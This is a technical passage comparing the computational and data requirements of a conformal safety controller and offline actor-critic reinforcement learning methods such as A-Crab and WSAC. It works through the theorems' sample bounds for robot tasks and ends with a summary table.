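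Finding the best policy and the best model together is usually NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix the sampled model for each episode and plan by simulation. The planner tries many random variations on its current plan and combines them, giving more weight to those with a lower running cost. For the pendulum, it plans 15 steps ahead, and it replans at every step.

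If the planner tries 1,000 sequences per decision, it makes 15,000 predictions each time, or 300,000 per second at the pendulum's 20 decisions per second. With 200 features per prediction, it evaluates 60 million sines and cosines per second, which is manageable. An exact Gaussian process trained on 50 pendulum episodes would compare each query with 7,500 data points, or make 2.25 billion comparisons per second, just to predict the average drift. The mobile robot makes 100 decisions per second, so its planner has 10 milliseconds for each.

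Heavy computation can become a safety problem outside simulation. A simulation can pause until the planner finishes, but a real robot needs a default action for when the planner misses its deadline. An obvious default, such as repeating the last command, hasn't passed the safety test.

The safety test takes only one prediction and one comparison, but finding a substitute for a rejected action can take longer. This is simple for the mobile robot. Its next position must lie outside a disc, so the controller can move the planned position straight outwards, as long as the drift doesn't depend on the action and the motors are strong enough. With more complicated dynamics, the permitted actions may form several separate regions, and a numerical solver could return an action that isn't the nearest permitted one to the original, or fail to find any in time.

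A policy from offline learning avoids this work because it chooses an action with one pass through a neural network. Conformal policy control needs an intermediate amount of computation because it may draw and reject several actions before accepting one.

### From convergence rates to amounts of data

The theorems for offline learning state how fast the error shrinks as the dataset grows. If the error is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, halving it takes $2^2=4$ times as much data. If it is proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, halving it takes $2^3=8$ times as much. The gap widens as the target gets stricter:

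| Proven rate | Methods | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N^{-1/2}$ | A-Crab, WSAC | 4 times | 100 times |
| $N^{-1/3}$ | ATAC | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| $N^{-1/5}$ | Bellman-consistent pessimism, penalty version | 32 times | 100,000 times |

A rate says nothing about the size of the error to begin with. For that we have to put numbers into the bound. The leading term in Zhu and colleagues' theorem for A-Crab is $VC\sqrt{L/N}$, where $V$ is the largest possible value, $C$ the averaged concentrability and $L$ the logarithmic term for the size of the candidate classes. Take $\gamma=0.99$, so that $V=100$, with $C=1.41$ and $L=50$. For an error of 0.1 in the average reward per step,

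$$N=\left(\frac{100\times1.41}{0.1}\right)^2\times50\approx 100\text{ million},$$

before constants. At 100 steps per second, a robot would need about 12 days of continuous driving to record that much. It would really need longer, because successive steps in a log are not independent. With only a million recorded steps, the leading term is about 1, which is the entire range of the average reward.

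The 100 million is the product of four factors: $V^2=10{,}000$ from the length of the task, 100 from the target accuracy, 2 from the coverage and 50 from the number of candidates. With $\gamma=0.9$, $V$ would be 10 and the total would drop to about 1 million.

Coverage contributes little here because $C=1.41$ is a favourable case, from the earlier example of a policy that takes a rare action 1% of the time. For a policy that always takes that action, $C$ is 100 and the requirement rises to 500 billion steps.

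The value of 50 for the logarithmic term is also modest. It corresponds to about 6 million candidates in each of the three classes (value functions, policies and weights) at 95% confidence. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. More refined measures of a network's capacity give smaller figures, but the theorem as stated uses the number of candidates.

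An accuracy of 0.1 would also be far too coarse for safety. Wei and colleagues' theorem for WSAC gives the same statistical error for cost as for reward. If the designers allow contact on 2% of steps, an error of 0.1 in the average cost is five times the limit. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10 billion steps, or more than three years of driving, and the error would still be half the limit.

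In practice, the requirement may be much lower. The proof allows for errors as large as $V=100$ at each recorded step, but in many tasks a sensible value function would never be that far off. If the errors, and the differences in value between actions, never exceeded 1, the leading term would require only about 10,000 steps. The theorem's second term, which depends on the largest importance weight, would then matter more, requiring about 50,000 steps if that weight were 100. The number of steps needed for a given robot could lie almost anywhere between these extremes, so engineers can't use the theorem to decide how much data to collect.

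### What "computationally efficient" leaves out

Zhu and colleagues describe A-Crab as statistically optimal and computationally efficient. The efficiency claim assumes that the program can solve the critic's problem in every round. That problem is hard because it combines a minimum over value functions with a maximum over importance weights.

Zhu and colleagues argue that A-Crab's search problem is generally smaller than ATAC's. A-Crab's class of weights only has to include the weights of one comparison policy, while ATAC searches twice over a class that has to contain the value functions of every policy. But A-Crab's search can still be impractical, since with 6 million value functions and 6 million weight functions, trying every pair means checking about 40 trillion combinations per round.

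When every value function is a weighted sum of known features and the list of importance weights is short, each average Bellman error is linear in the coefficients. The critic's problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With neural networks, the errors are no longer linear in the parameters, and no general method is guaranteed to find the minimum in a reasonable time.

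Computation also grows with the number of rounds, since each round requires solving a new critic's problem. Under the standard update, the actor's average regret is on the order of $V\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|/K}$ after $K$ rounds with $|\mathcal A|$ actions. With $V=100$ and two actions, getting this below 0.1 takes about 700,000 rounds. The policy in each round also depends on the sum of all the critics' functions so far. If the functions are linear, the program can add up their coefficients and keep a single vector, but with neural networks it would have to store every critic.

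These difficulties persist even with linear functions in the setting of Golowich and Moitra, where only the reward plus the best next value has to be close to linear. They point out that earlier actor-critic methods, including ATAC and the method of Xie and colleagues, can be adapted to this setting, but the adapted methods either have a worse statistical rate or are computationally intractable.

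That remark doesn't list A-Crab, but A-Crab's theorem has a problem too. The actor's standard exponential update produces softmax policies. Golowich and Moitra show that under a softmax policy, the reward plus the *average* next value need not be linear, even when the condition on the *best* next value holds exactly. A linear class may therefore lack the Q-functions that A-Crab requires. A richer class could contain them, but the critic's problem may then no longer be easy to solve.

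Their algorithm changes the actor, which now adds random noise to the coefficients of a linear scoring function and takes the action with the highest score. Under such a policy, the reward plus the average next value stays nearly linear, and the critic only has to solve a convex problem. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time without assuming a solver for a harder problem.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that can still be very long. In every round, it draws the noise repeatedly to estimate how the current policy would act at each recorded next state, and the prescribed number of draws grows with the dataset. With 10 features, 100-step episodes and a million recorded steps, the prescribed number is about 60 million draws per recorded step, or $6\times10^{13}$ per round. Reaching an optimisation error of 0.1 per step takes at least 20,000 rounds. Far fewer draws might work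 in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that.

Each round of WSAC includes two of these critic problems, one for reward and one for cost. Wei and colleagues call it very efficient compared with earlier safe offline methods because it needs no inner loop to adjust the weight on cost and no separate procedure to evaluate each policy. Both differences save computation, but WSAC must still solve the two critic problems.

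In practice, researchers run simplified programs that need much less computation but aren't covered by the theorems. Wei and colleagues trained theirs on an RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, for 30,000 updates. Each update used a batch of 512 recorded steps, for a total of about 15 million, counting repeats.

Tuning requires additional computation. Zhu and colleagues searched over eight values of one constant, which takes at least eight training runs per dataset instead of one. Wei and colleagues set three constants separately for each environment. They also evaluated the policy over 20 episodes every 500 updates, for a total of 1,200 simulated episodes per training run. These evaluations are easy to run in a simulator but would be slow and risky on a real robot.

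### The two approaches compared

The table sets Zhou and colleagues' controller beside the importance-weighted actor-critics, A-Crab and WSAC.

| | Adaptive conformal controller | Importance-weighted actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A small safe dataset to start with, then new data from every step the robot takes | A fixed log that covers the comparison policy; four times as much to halve the error |
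| Work in training | Refitting the drift model each episode; cubic in the number of data points for a Gaussian process, or in the number of features for the approximation | Many rounds of a hard min-max problem in theory; ordinary neural network training in practice |
| Work per action | Thousands of simulated steps, then a safety test and sometimes a search for another action | One pass through the policy network |
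| Safety notion | Predictions miss by more than the margin on at most a chosen share of steps in the long run | WSAC: expected cumulative cost close to or below the reference policy's; A-Crab: none |
| Main assumption | Some available action always passes the test, or the robot has a safe fallback | The chosen classes contain the value functions of all candidate policies and the weights of the comparison policy |
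| Typical failure | Misses cluster beside the obstacle, or the margin becomes infinite and the robot has no fallback | The reference policy is itself unsafe, or the log has too little data near the danger |
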